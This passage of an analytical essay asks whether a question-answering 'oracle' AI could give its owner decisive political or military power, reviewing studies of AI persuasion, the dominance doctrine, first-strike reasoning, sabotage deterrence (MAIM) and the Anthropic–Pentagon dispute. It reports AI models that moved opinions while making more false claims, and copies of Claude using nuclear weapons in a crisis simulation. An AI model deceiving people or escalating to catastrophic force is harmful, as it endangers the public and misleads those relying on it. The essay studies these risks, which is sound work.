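Advice can also help an owner find willing people. In the ten-person plan, suppose an oracle's suggestions about whom to ask and what to offer raise each person's chance of agreeing from 90% to 99%. The plan's chance of going ahead then rises from 35% to 90%. Everyone is still free to refuse, but the owner asks only people who are unlikely to. An owner allied with a general could also ask the oracle every morning whether the time was right, and wait until the odds were excellent.

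Some answers take hardly any human help to carry out. An owner could ask an oracle to write a program that breaks into a computer network, or one that works as an agent, and then run it. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the owner would now have an AI that acts. Most leading models already work as agents, so a company that sells only answers could usually build an agent easily and is choosing not to sell one. It could change its mind if a competitor started to win its customers.

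An owner who doesn't fully trust an oracle might find it more useful for weapons than for politics. Bostrom pointed out that even an untrustworthy oracle can help with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Engineers can test a missile design on a range. But if an oracle recommends offering the farmers' party a ministry, the owner can only test the advice by making the offer.

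### How persuasive is AI now?

A political adviser needs to be able to change people's minds in conversation, a skill researchers have studied closely. Vargiu and Nai (2025) reviewed two large studies in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the first, by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support towards the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical political advertisement does. About a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the shift was more than 10 points.

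The other study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 76,977 responses from British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to give facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the person added less than one. According to Vargiu and Nai, a version that combined all the methods moved opinion by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first, but it also made more false claims.

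*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had strong reasons to win. These were the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and prepared for hours, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Those who did best in the study could win up to £1,000. Members of the public chatted by text with either a person or an AI, and the table shows how far the conversations moved their opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

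| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI still stayed about 4 points ahead of these coached debaters. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and keep its messages as short as the debaters'. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

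When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A party that relied on such conversations would need to hold them shortly before each election or keep repeating them.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Facts worked best for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures. The additional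 signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

### Why opinion shifts do not measure strategic advice

These experiments show that AI is already better than skilled people at persuasion, which is one part of politics. They are weak evidence about whether an owner with better advice would defeat a rival, because much of strategy is deciding whom to persuade and of what. For example, an adviser might tell a party to drop a fuel tax so that the farmers' party will vote for the budget. This would win the vote without changing anyone's opinion about fuel taxes, so an experiment that measured opinions would record no effect.

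The AI in these experiments also spoke to people directly, while an oracle's owner would often have to speak for himself. A prime minister repeating an oracle's arguments at a meeting can speak only at human speed, and at that speed the AI was no better than well-prepared debaters. The owner would gain more by letting millions of voters chat with the system themselves. That might still count as answering questions, but the answers would no longer go only to the owner.

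The people in the experiments were mostly strangers paid to take part, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real politics people hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. A general deciding whether to join a coup may be risking his life, and his friends will be arguing with him too. Experienced negotiators and politicians may also be harder to beat than debaters, and these studies didn't test them.

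A strategist would want to know how to win over a particular general, but the evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one team found messages matched to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's team found only small effects. An intelligence service would know far more about a general than these researchers knew about their participants, so its tailored messages may have larger effects.

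Simulations of international crises come closer to testing strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing sides in nuclear crises. Two copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, treated each other's threats as more credible than any other pair of players did, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. The result suggests that an adviser who makes an actor's threats more believable could make war more likely. But the models made the decisions themselves instead of advising someone, and both sides used the same model, so the game can't show what happens when only one side has good advice.

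### Could an oracle give its owner a decisive lead?

Many people who expect AI to make one actor dominant expect it to do more than improve that actor's negotiating. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead grows quickly. They then expect the leader to use its AI to develop new weapons and defences, and eventually to be able to disarm every rival at little risk to itself.

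Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival when its AI becomes able to do AI research, and its progress then becomes ten times as fast. The six-month lead will now matter far more, because the company will make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival reaches the same point.

A real restriction to answering questions would considerably slow "intelligence recursion", which AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. An AI that only answers questions cannot do this, because a person has to run each experiment and come back with the results. An owner who kept to the restriction would therefore largely give up what AI Frontiers considers the most plausible path to dominance. If competitors did not keep to it, they would pull ahead, and the owner would have a strong reason to abandon it too.

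Even a large lead might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still helped communists take power in much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and did not want another world war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a disagreement about whether AI could give a country a decisive lead. Some analysts fear it could find an enemy's missile submarines or shoot down all the enemy's missiles. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if superintelligent AI helped to plan them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives anyone a lasting lead.

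The chance of disarming a nuclear rival matters so much because of what happens if the attempt fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to hit back, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of the attempt. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize, V, satisfies:

V ≥ (I + (1 − π)D) / π

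If D is 100 and I is 2, the prize must be worth at least 920 when the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only about 13 when it has a 90% chance. An oracle whose advice raised the chance of success that far would greatly increase its owner's power, provided the owner already had missiles. According to the paper, no such restraint applies in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The paper assumes the winner will dominate the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate. If Fearon is right about countermeasures, that assumption is too strong.

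### Would rivals sabotage it?

A rival who expects to lose everything once the leader finishes has a reason to attack before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed making this threat a deliberate policy, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this policy, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and secret interference in the training of new models, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked.

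Deterring an AI owner by threat of force would work only if rivals could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, examines what this policy would need. Outsiders must be able to observe how far a project has got, and stopping it at that point must prevent the AI from becoming smarter than people. Judging the progress of a computer program is much harder than spotting a missile on its launch pad.

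In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney also think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, because the rules of such a confrontation are far less clear. They doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers replies that intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into dominance. It also argues that no powerful state would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. American assurances would not comfort Russia, for example.

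Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres to stop a project that looks harmless, especially while many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks alone could stop a project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. So the threat of sabotage is probably weakest early on, when sabotage would be safest, and strongest when the front-runner may be close to winning.

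Restricting the AI to answering questions would do little to reassure rivals. From outside, a data centre running such an AI looks much like one running agents, and rivals would fear new weapon designs from either. Inspectors could check what the system is connected to, but the owner would have to let them in and could remove the restriction after they left.

The advised party would have even less protection than a state, because it has no weapons to answer an attack with. It could hope that fear of the country's army would stop foreign governments from attacking its data centre. But it would then depend for protection on an army whose officers might be planning to arrest it.

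### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon?

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic, a leading AI company, without using military force. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

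In August a federal court in California found that the government had acted unconstitutionally by using a designation to retaliate against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The cases concerned parallel designations under different laws, so one ruling did not cancel the other (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

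The dispute involved coercion but not force. Anthropic refused and stayed in business, but its only defence was to go to court. Like the export order in June, the dispute shows that a state can put heavy pressure on an AI company through contracts and regulations alone, as long as the company depends on that state's laws and customers.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A ministry that relied on an oracle for advice would have the same worry, because the owner could change the answers without the ministry noticing. Restricting the AI to answering questions would therefore not remove this reason for the state to act against its owner.

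Anthropic's dispute with the government is weak evidence about what an owner could achieve by using superb AI advice to gain power. Anthropic received the designation, but it is not publicly known whether the company asked its models how to handle the dispute, or followed their advice if it did. Claude can also act as an agent, so it is not an oracle, and Anthropic was trying to limit how the government used its product rather than to dominate the government.

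The Anthropic case is also weak evidence about the owner of a far stronger system. The government could punish Anthropic partly because other companies sold models that were nearly as good. If one company's AI were years ahead of the rest, refusing to buy it would hurt the government much more, and officials might give the company whatever it asked for. Or they might decide that nobody outside the government should own such a system, and take it.

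American presidents have tried to take over vital businesses before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In June the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to do this, and he returned the mills. The owner of a very advanced oracle might win in court just as quickly and still lose its advantage, because a government that held the system for two months could keep a copy.
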